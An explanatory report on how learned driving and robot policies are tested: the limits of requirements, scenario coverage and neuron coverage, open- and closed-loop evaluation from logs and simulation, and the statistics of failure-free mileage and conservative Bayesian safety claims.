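# Testing learned driving and robot behaviour: the limits of requirements and scenarios, and evaluation from recorded and simulated data

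## Learned robot and driving systems, and how software is normally tested

An embodied AI system is a machine, such as a car or a robot, in which a learned model chooses all or most of the physical actions. This model, called the policy, takes in sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs actions such as a steering angle or a gripper movement. To decide whether such a machine is reliable enough to use, engineers rely mostly on methods developed for hand-written software.

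A programmer can write a rule that divides the distance to the object ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing, and brakes if the result, the time to collision, is under four seconds. Anyone can find the four in that rule and change it to a three. A learned policy contains no such line, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody knows what most of these parameters do individually. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that if a network mistakes a cat for a dog, no engineer can find the place in the code where it went wrong and repair it.

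Many self-driving cars mix the two. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical modular design as a chain of programs that locate the car on a map, detect the objects around it, forecast where those objects will go, plan a path, and turn the path into steering and braking. Some of these modules contain learned parts, but engineers define what passes between them, so after a mistake they can look at the list of detected objects and check whether the list or the plan was wrong. According to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), modular systems behave predictably within their established capabilities but discard information, since they commonly reduce each moving object to a three-dimensional box. The planner then has no access to details such as a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

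A system trained end to end uses a single learned model to turn sensor data into controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of rule-based C++ with one neural network. Developers usually train such models in two stages. In imitation learning, the model learns to predict what human drivers did in recorded traffic. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for outcomes such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions by the human driver, often in simulated situations too rare or dangerous to collect on the road. In both stages, the desired behaviour is defined only by the examples and rewards, and nobody writes down what the car should do at a particular junction.

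### One braking requirement, from wording to test

Ordinary software engineering starts with written requirements, which state what the system must do, and proceeds through design to code. Unit tests then check single pieces of code, integration tests check that the pieces work together, and finally system tests check the whole product. In requirements-based testing, engineers derive tests from the requirements and check that the system meets each one.

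Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published every step of this sequence for SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its main requirement is that the car shall brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The team split this into two requirements. The system must recognise the pedestrian whenever the radar gives a time to collision under four seconds, and it must reject objects unlike anything in its training data, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. To meet these requirements, a radar module computes the time to collision, a learned detector detects pedestrians in the camera image, a "safety cage" filters out unfamiliar input, and a brake module brakes the car.

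The team also had to state an operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and tasks for which a system is declared fit (driving standards call it the "operational design domain"). SMIRK's is very narrow, covering only single-lane rural asphalt in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Conventional unit tests cover the hand-written Python, but the detector, a network with about 7.5 million parameters, needed a different approach. Its requirements replace the original "if and only if" with percentages. The detector must find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. The original requirement doesn't imply the 93% figure, which the team took from a worked example in published safety guidance and then checked was adequate. On images not used in training, the detector scored 96.1%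 within 80 metres on its own and 94.4% with the safety cage added.

For the system tests, the team ran the complete program in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which left barely one second before impact.

Whether those two runs are failures depends on the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether an observed behaviour passes or fails. In SMIRK's test table, a run passes if the system starts emergency braking, so all 25 runs pass. Those two runs would have failed if the oracle had been based on contact.

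Borg and colleagues assembled the requirements, data descriptions and test results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their safety case covers only a car that meets one pedestrian at a time in good weather, yet the guidance they followed prescribes 34 separate documents and data sets for the learned component alone.

### Scenarios and coverage

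SMIRK's 25 encounters are an example of scenario-based testing, which runs the system through described situations, such as a car cutting in or a child crossing, and judges its behaviour in each. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) calls it a primary assurance method for driving and robotics. It extends requirements-based testing because a scenario must specify details that a requirement about braking leaves open, including who is on the road, how fast they move and what they do next.

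Regulators work in a similar way. The US rule in the eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a car to brake automatically when a collision with the vehicle ahead is imminent, at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h. One of its tests places a stationary dummy vehicle in the car's path. The tester picks a speed between 10 and 80 km/h and holds it to within 1.6 km/h, starting five seconds before the projected impact, or about 111 metres away at 80 km/h. The driver does not brake. The run ends when the car stops before reaching the dummy vehicle or touches it, and any contact is a failure.

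The test covers fewer conditions than the requirement it checks. It takes place in daytime without rain, on a dry track free of debris, and the speed never exceeds 100 km/h, even in the versions where the driver also brakes. No collision test checks the requirement that the system work at 140 km/h. Cars have difficulty even within the tested range. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, proposed moving the main compliance date from 2029 to 2031 in its November 2026 notice, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, after its preliminary tests showed 2025 models struggling to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

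Testers cannot run every situation, so they need a coverage criterion, a rule for deciding when enough of the code, inputs or situations has been tested. For SMIRK, the team varied six factors: the pedestrian's starting position, the distance, the pedestrian's appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. They divided each factor into a few classes, such as "close", "medium" and "far", which gave 2,430 combinations. They then used a pairwise criterion, which requires every pair of classes from different factors to occur together in at least one run. They reported meeting it with 25 runs.

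Strictly, 25 runs cannot cover every pairing of appearance and walking direction, because six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs and each run can contain only one. In the published list, a pedestrian walks straight towards the car in only one run, and that run is one of the two that ended in a collision. A coverage figure is informative only about the classes that someone thought to include, and only if someone checks the count.

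### What ordinary testing takes for granted

This procedure works well for hand-written software, under three assumptions that engineers rarely need to state. The first is that someone can write down the desired behaviour, because a test needs an expected result. A payroll program or a radar calculation has one.

Another assumption is that inputs fall into classes that behave alike. Wiesbrock gives the textbook version, the uniformity hypothesis, in which testers divide the inputs until any two cases in the same class are equally suitable for exposing a given error. If distances between 25 and 50 metres form one class, a single run at 30 metres can represent them all. The assumption has a basis in hand-written code, because inputs that take the same branch of the program are treated the same way, and a programmer can see where the branches are.

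Finally, a small change should have local effects. An engineer who corrects the radar calculation reruns the tests for that module and a selection of the others, and keeps the earlier results for everything the change could not have affected. This is reasonable when modules have clear boundaries. It is less reasonable with a learned component, because retraining a network can alter every parameter at once. Even a change that leaves the network alone can have large effects. Adding the safety cage to SMIRK's detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972.

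Learned behaviour breaks these assumptions more badly in some systems than in others. Kolhar (2026) builds structured test suites as a test engineer at the humanoid-robot maker Figure AI. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar argues from this experience that such suites still work reasonably well for remotely operated robots and for robots that imitate recorded demonstrations, provided testers deliberately probe beyond the demonstrations. For robots that find their own solutions by reinforcement learning, Kolhar considers listing test cases futile, because the range of possible behaviour is too large to enumerate. This is one practitioner's opinion, without test data to support it.

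### A car drifting from its lane

Much of the evidence on learned driving comes from logs. A log records the sensor data, the actions and the surrounding objects during a drive or a robot run. A policy can be tested on this data in open loop or closed loop. An open-loop test scores the actions that the policy proposes without letting them change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, on a real machine or in simulation, the policy's actions affect what its sensors receive next.

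Suppose a human drives at 20 metres per second along the centre of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide, while a camera records ten frames per second. The car is 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 85 centimetres on each side. Policy A always points the car half a degree too far to the left. Policy B points it a full degree off, alternating between left and right each frame.

In an open-loop test, policy A looks twice as good as policy B. Its error is half a degree on every frame. This error doesn't accumulate, because each new frame comes from the human's drive and again shows the road from the centre of the lane. When the policies steer the car, policy A drifts about 17 centimetres a second, and after five seconds its left wheels are over the line. Policy B wobbles by three or four centimetres but stays in its lane.

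Policy A might correct itself once its camera shows the lane from too far left. The log cannot show whether it would, because the human never drove there and the log contains no such frames. A policy trained by imitation has the same gap in its training data. Careful drivers provide few examples of recovering from a drift, so the policy's error may well grow as the view becomes less familiar.

The same distinction applies to the SMIRK tests. The car stood still while the team generated the images for the detector, so scores on those images could not show how braking changes the next image. The scores could also be too low, because the detector lost marks for drawing a box of the wrong size around a pedestrian, although braking would have been correct. Borg and colleagues conclude that tests of the whole running system are critically needed.

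### Judging a policy by a distribution of outcomes

The data-driven proposal is to treat a test as a sample of situations rather than a checklist. Testers run the policy through many recorded or generated situations and report the distribution of outcomes, including how often it crashes, how close it comes to crashing, and how often it completes the task. The mix of situations then matters as much as their number. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, and a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. Both measurements are correct for their samples, but the real ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. Wiesbrock therefore wants a model of the operating domain that includes how often each kind of situation occurs, and draws test cases from it at those frequencies. The benchmark itself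 also needs checking. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, observe that a robot benchmark combines environments, task descriptions, success conditions and scoring scripts, and that many of its defects become visible only after someone runs a robot policy on it.

Logs alone are not enough for closed-loop testing, because a car that drifts off its recorded path needs sensor views that the log doesn't contain. Developers therefore generate the missing views. A neural reconstruction is a learned 3D model of a recorded scene that software can render from new viewpoints, for instance from 80 centimetres further left. A world model is a generative model that predicts future sensor readings from past ones and the policy's actions. Both can be wrong, and the difference between a system's performance in simulation and in the world is called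 the reality gap.

Researchers measure that gap by running the same policies in simulation and in reality and comparing the scores. For example, three robot policies might succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and in 50%, 30% and 35% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is about 0.91 here. It is high even though the simulator understates every policy's success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, because correlation ignores a constant offset. The simulator also puts the second and third policies in the opposite order from reality, which is called a rank violation and is weighted by the real difference between the two policies, here five points. A developer could use these simulated results to choose the best of the three policies, but a regulator who used them to estimate how often that policy fails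 would get 50% instead of 20%.

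## How many failure-free miles show that a system is safe

The most direct way to avoid the reality gap is to drive the car in ordinary traffic and count its failures. This needs no simulator, and the test oracle can be as simple as whether anyone died. But serious failures are so rare that a failure-free record is only weak evidence of safety until the car has driven an extremely long distance.

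### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a car has the same chance r of failing in each mile, regardless of what happens in the others. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, so the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r, this is almost exactly exp(−rn), or e raised to the power −rn, where e ≈ 2.718. A car that fails once per million miles on average therefore has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing, but only a 5% chance of driving three million.

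In the usual test, the tester picks the highest acceptable failure rate per mile, r, and finds the distance in miles, n, that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of driving without a failure. Setting exp(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996, or about 3, so n ≈ 3/r. If the car drives n miles without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive that far without a death to support the claim that its death rate is no higher.

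A test that allows one death requires more miles. The chance of at most one failure in n miles is exp(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5% when rn reaches 4.74, or about 435 million miles. Allowing two deaths takes about 578 million. The tester has to decide how many deaths to allow before the test starts. A tester who plans to drive 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after one death has two chances to pass, so a car no safer than a human driver would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

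The same formula works for robots, with trials in place of miles. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 with one. At two minutes per trial, 3,000 trials take 100 hours, which a laboratory can manage for one task but not for hundreds.

The 95% confidence level means that a car no safer than human drivers would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that a car that passes is safe. The test also often fails cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

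### The RAND study

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, converts these distances into years. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers about 22 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. At the time of the study, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, though driverless fleets have driven far more since.

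If nobody dies in the 275 million miles, they show only that the car's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the car's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to record that many.

The distance needed to show that the car is safer than human drivers depends on how much safer it is. For a car with a death rate 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 5 billion miles would give an even chance of a statistically significant result, and about 11 billion an 80% chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so small improvements take many more miles to prove. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for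 the 100 cars.

| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

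Injuries and crashes happen often enough to measure, but they are an imperfect substitute for deaths, since a car that makes different mistakes from a human may have a different proportion of fatal crashes. The human figures are uncertain too. Adjusting for unreported crashes raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, and the US death rate per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, warns that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their cars look safer. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) gives the example of comparing a car's record in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes high-risk ones.

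RAND's conclusion that developers cannot show a system is safe by driving it applies to testing before release. A fleet of 10,000 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but the system would already have been released, and the public would be taking part in the test.

### Earlier arguments from aviation

Aviation faced this problem decades earlier, with a much stricter target. Civil aircraft rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. With human drivers, US roads have about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving, assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour.

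Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through the aviation case at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they run 10,000 copies at once.

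Engineers repair faults as they find them, so reliability keeps improving. Butler and Finelli used a statistical model to extrapolate this improvement instead of waiting for it, with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithm of these figures and extended it. Even if the trend held perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

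Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining faults each cause failures very rarely. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command-and-control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the mean time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

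They also used Bayesian statistics to work out what a failure-free record implies about the future. In this approach, an observer starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate, and revises it as results come in. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen t failure-free hours should put the chance of s more at t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100 is 91%, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Likewise, this observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

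Adding a second, separately developed program doesn't solve the problem. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 100 million hours. Experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed found much smaller gains, partly because some inputs are difficult for every program. A car with two separately trained pedestrian detectors has the same weakness if one unusual costume can confuse both. A tester would have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, and these are too rare to observe.

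### Changing conditions and changing software

The formula n = 3.0/r assumes that the failure rate is the same throughout the test and in later use. In practice, the rate depends on the mix of conditions. For example, a car might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on dry roads and 10 on snow. If 1% of its test miles are snowy, its overall rate is about 0.6, well below the human rate of 1.09. In a city where 10% of the miles are snowy, the same car has a rate of 1.45. The arithmetic is the same as in Wiesbrock's cats and dogs example. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another.

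Software updates are a bigger problem, because they can change the failure rate in every condition at once. Koopman points out that updates may come weekly, and that each one may invalidate previous experience. RAND's 100 cars would drive 420,000 miles in a week. If the tester counts only those miles, a week without a death supports the claim that the current version causes fewer than about 710 deaths per 100 million miles, which is far too high a limit to show that the system is safe.

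Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too strict when the update only corrects a spelling mistake on the passenger's screen. But keeping them requires showing that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault that could do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. Engineers who retrain a driving policy can hardly justify a shorter run by arguing that the change was local.

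### Many causes, each of them rare

The calculations so far count failures without distinguishing their causes, but a developer who wants to repair the car also needs to know how many different causes there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars. Each meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average and completes a billion test miles.

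The first car has 100 possible surprises, each appearing once in 100 million miles. During the test, each appears about ten times, and the engineers may be able to fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each appearing once in 100 billion miles. The test reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

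Both cars have about 1,000 dangerous surprises during the test. Nearly all of the first car's surprises repeat an earlier cause, while only about five of the second car's do. A simple count doesn't show this difference, so developers who report failures should also report how many had a cause they had never seen before.

A distribution has a "heavy tail" when very many rare events together carry a large share of the risk. A heavy tail does not change the 275-million-mile figure, because a failure-free run limits the total failure rate whether the causes are few or many. But it undermines the plan of driving, fixing what fails and driving again. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues only that a heavy tail could make acceptable safety unreachable by this route. Nobody has measured the tail for driving in the way these examples assume, although the software faults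 that appear once in 5,000 years suggest that such tails exist.

More recently, Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed pole, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round. Training data may include plenty of signs, poles and people but no examples of this difference. Retraining on a known failure may not fix it. Koopman cites a press report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help the driverless-taxi company Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove, but presents this as speculation.

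Rarity also makes it harder to train the policy. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the title phrase for events so improbable that most available data contain little information about them. During training, an algorithm averages over many driving samples to estimate how each parameter should change. If only one sample in a million is informative about safety, the other 999,999 add noise without adding to the average. Liu and Feng prove that, if ordinary samples are as noisy as critical ones, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times larger than if the algorithm used the critical samples alone. This assumption is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are close to random.

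They propose concentrating on the informative events, which must include near misses as well as crashes because a policy also has to learn what prevented the crash. Faster methods of estimating how often rare failures occur use the same idea.

### Counting the evidence from before the road test

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have reviewed the design, tested the parts and run simulations. The calculation that gives 275 million miles leaves out this evidence. The Bayesian method can include it through the prior, but to specify a complete prior, engineers would have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and none knows enough to do that. If they choose a distribution for convenience instead, they add assumptions that may determine the result.

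Conservative Bayesian inference can be used when an expert can state only a limited prior belief about a system. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed an early form of the method, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars. In the 2020 paper's example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and are 90% confident, before road testing, that they have succeeded. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

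For a test without deaths, the least favourable prior places the 90% on a car that exactly meets the goal and the remaining 10% on a car barely worse than a human, which is the unsafe car hardest to expose by driving. The starting odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the good car, and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 2.11. Driving n miles without a death multiplies them by exp((h − g)n), where h is the human death rate and g is the goal. Reaching 95% confidence therefore takes about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's distance.

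The saving in miles comes entirely from the developers' prior confidence that the system is safe. If that confidence is 10%, failure-free driving has to multiply the odds that the system is safe by 171, which takes 476 million miles. At 50%, it takes 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's figure. At 95%, it takes none, because the developers already have the required confidence.

The same applies to the robot that must succeed 99.9% of the time. If its developers are already 90% confident that it succeeds 99.99% of the time, they need about 830 failure-free trials instead of 3,000.

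A single death removes the advantage of the 90% prior. The least favourable prior then places the 90% on a car so close to perfect that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is a bad one. Zhao and colleagues calculated that supporting a bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death would take 3.9 billion miles with the 90% prior, compared with 1.15 billion with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely. Their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to show parity with human drivers after one death, more than three times the 435 million of the standard calculation.

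Their method also gives the number of miles an updated version must drive. If the old version has driven 69 million failure-free miles and the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, it needs about 19 million, which would take RAND's 100 cars more than ten months. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. Developers who update every week therefore need extremely strong grounds for believing that each new version is no worse than the last. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change.

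### What the prior must rest on

The 90% must be based on evidence rather than the developers' optimism. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the proportion of similar systems that passed similar verification and turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. Failure-free simulated driving could then raise the figure, to the extent that the assessor trusts the simulator.

That history is hard to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight successes. For a car meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers, confirming even one success from road data would take 27.5 billion failure-free miles. The earlier products must also resemble the new one, and when they wrote, there was no accepted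 way to measure how similar two software systems are.

A more promising basis for a safety argument is a separate safety system, simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means. Koopman describes a pair of programs called the doer and the checker. The doer may be a learned policy that nobody fully trusts. The checker is ordinary software that stops the car when the doer's command is unsafe, so the safety argument rests on the checker alone. This works best when the safety check needs only simple measurements, such as the car's speed against a limit. A checker that must recognise a pedestrian needs perception, which Koopman considers uniquely difficult to assure.

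Testing the checker requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a checker that makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions and gets four wrong, two by stopping the car needlessly and two by missing a danger. If the log records four failures but not their types, the assessor cannot tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can get a dangerously optimistic estimate. Classifying the errors is difficult, because when the checker brakes and nothing happens, an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to judge whether it was necessary.

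## Why requirements and coverage measures do not fit learned behaviour

Engineers can verify a checker only if they can state exactly what it must check. They can state a speed limit in one line, but nobody has written an equivalent rule for recognising a pedestrian. Without such a rule, it is hard to write requirements, measure coverage or decide whether a test has passed.

### Requirements without a specification

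ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, meaning safety from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers following it list the hazards, rate the rigour each one needs on a scale from A to D (the strictest), and derive requirements from the hazards. An assessor can then trace any piece of the program back to a hazard.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examines how training a component instead of programming it affects this chain. "Identify pedestrians" works as a high-level requirement because engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian. They should next describe fully what counts as a pedestrian, but they have only a training set. Any training set is incomplete, so they cannot show that a network trained on it meets the requirement in every case.

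Salay and colleagues doubt that more effort would produce the missing description, because "pedestrian" is a human category that rules capture only partly. A rule that a pedestrian is an upright figure on two legs leaves out a wheelchair user and a child crouching to tie a shoe, but includes a shop-window mannequin. "Drive considerately" is even harder to specify, since a gap that is polite on a quiet road may hold up the drivers behind in heavy traffic. They conclude that functions like these may require machine learning, and that the standard should demand a complete specification only where one is possible. Partial rules can still help. For example, if pedestrians are always under nine feet tall, software can reject any taller object that it has classified as a pedestrian.

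Salay and colleagues also assessed the standard's 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to individual components. About 40% of those 34, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, make no sense for a trained model. Others, such as testing at boundary values, apply unchanged. This assessment assumes that the learned components sit inside a hand-written architecture. Although carmakers have built end-to-end systems, Salay and colleagues advised against encouraging them, because any internal structure that emerges in training can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain on slightly different data.

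### How newer standards respond

ISO 26262 treats a system's intended behaviour as safe and covers faults that make the system depart from it. But a detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when the hardware works and the code runs as written. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers these failures. Engineers following it look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour, test known scenarios, and separately estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. They can't derive tests for unknown scenarios from requirements, so the estimate has to draw on evidence such as long-term driving, which is subject to the mileage problem.

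ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that AI is too varied and changes too quickly. Developers must instead build a safety argument for each project, including requirements for the data. In March 2026, ISO received a proposal for a fuller series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) would set general requirements for any AI method.

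*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. From an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and the car's braking distance, the example derives a requirement that the detector find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames. It then combines this requirement with limits on false alarms and position errors into a minimum score of 0.90 on a single measure of detection quality. The detector must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign, and the data must include every viable combination of these conditions.

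Each step is reasonable, but the resulting numbers allow failures that the original requirement did not. A detector can meet the 95% figure by missing one frame in twenty at random, or by detecting nineteen signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. Random misses are probably harmless, because the car gets many looks at each sign, but a car that never detects a stop sign can drive through the junction without stopping.

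The data requirement is also hard to meet. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 types of sign in the data. The data set has about 52,000 images, fewer than one per combination. Some combinations are not viable, and Hawkins fills gaps with artificial rain, fog and glare. Even so, the detector's behaviour in most combinations has to be inferred from its behaviour in others.

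### Running every line of a program

Testers of ordinary software have a better way to look for gaps, because they can measure how much of the program their tests have used. Consider a simplified braking rule:

```
if time_to_collision < 4 and pedestrian_detected:
    brake()
```

Four tests cover all the possibilities. The last column gives the result if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" by mistake.

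| Test | Under 4 seconds? | Pedestrian detected? | Correct program | Program with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Brakes | Brakes |
| 2 | No | No | Drives on | Drives on |
| 3 | Yes | No | Drives on | Brakes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Drives on | Brakes |

Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and test 1 alone reaches 100%. Branch coverage requires the decision to be true at least once and false at least once, so it also needs test 2. Condition coverage requires the same of each condition within the decision, and tests 1 and 2 achieve this too. Yet the faulty program passes both tests. A stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests that show each condition changing the outcome by itself. Tests 1, 3 and 4 do this, and tests 3 and 4 both expose the mistake.

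These criteria are useful because an unused branch identifies a kind of input that the programmer had in mind and nobody tested.

A neural network has almost no branches of this sort. Each of its units, called neurons, multiplies its inputs by learned parameters, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The same few lines of code perform this calculation for every neuron, whether the camera shows an empty road or a child running into it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks and reached 100% line coverage for every network.

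### Neuron coverage and its successors

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons n in N with out(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons in N).

The ten inputs covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in three steering networks, with outputs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a coverage threshold of 0.75. Pei and colleagues reasoned that each neuron tends to respond to a different feature, so an uncovered neuron would be like a branch of code that the tests never ran. As evidence, they found that in a network for reading handwritten digits, two images of the same digit shared on average 74 of about 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared 46.

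Their tool, DeepXplore, alters images to activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guard rail when the image was slightly darker. It is less clear whether neuron coverage helped find these errors. In one experiment on images of digits, making coverage part of the search goal raised coverage from 69.4% to 70.6% and produced more varied images, but reduced the number of disagreements found from 871 to 776.

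Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea more directly. They took algorithms that make small changes to an image to fool a network, and added an adjustable term that rewards activating more neurons. They used the modified algorithms to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks, including two that steer cars, and checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage fooled the networks more often.

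Higher neuron coverage usually did not go with a larger share of images that fooled the network. Of the 64 correlations measured, only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As the weight on activating neurons rose from zero to 100,000, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. These results concern artificial attacks rather than failures on the road. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they do not call it useless.

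*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. Inputs that fool a network exist almost everywhere in the space that these criteria divide, while natural images are sparse. A tool that searches for fooling inputs will therefore find many, whether or not it covers the space well.

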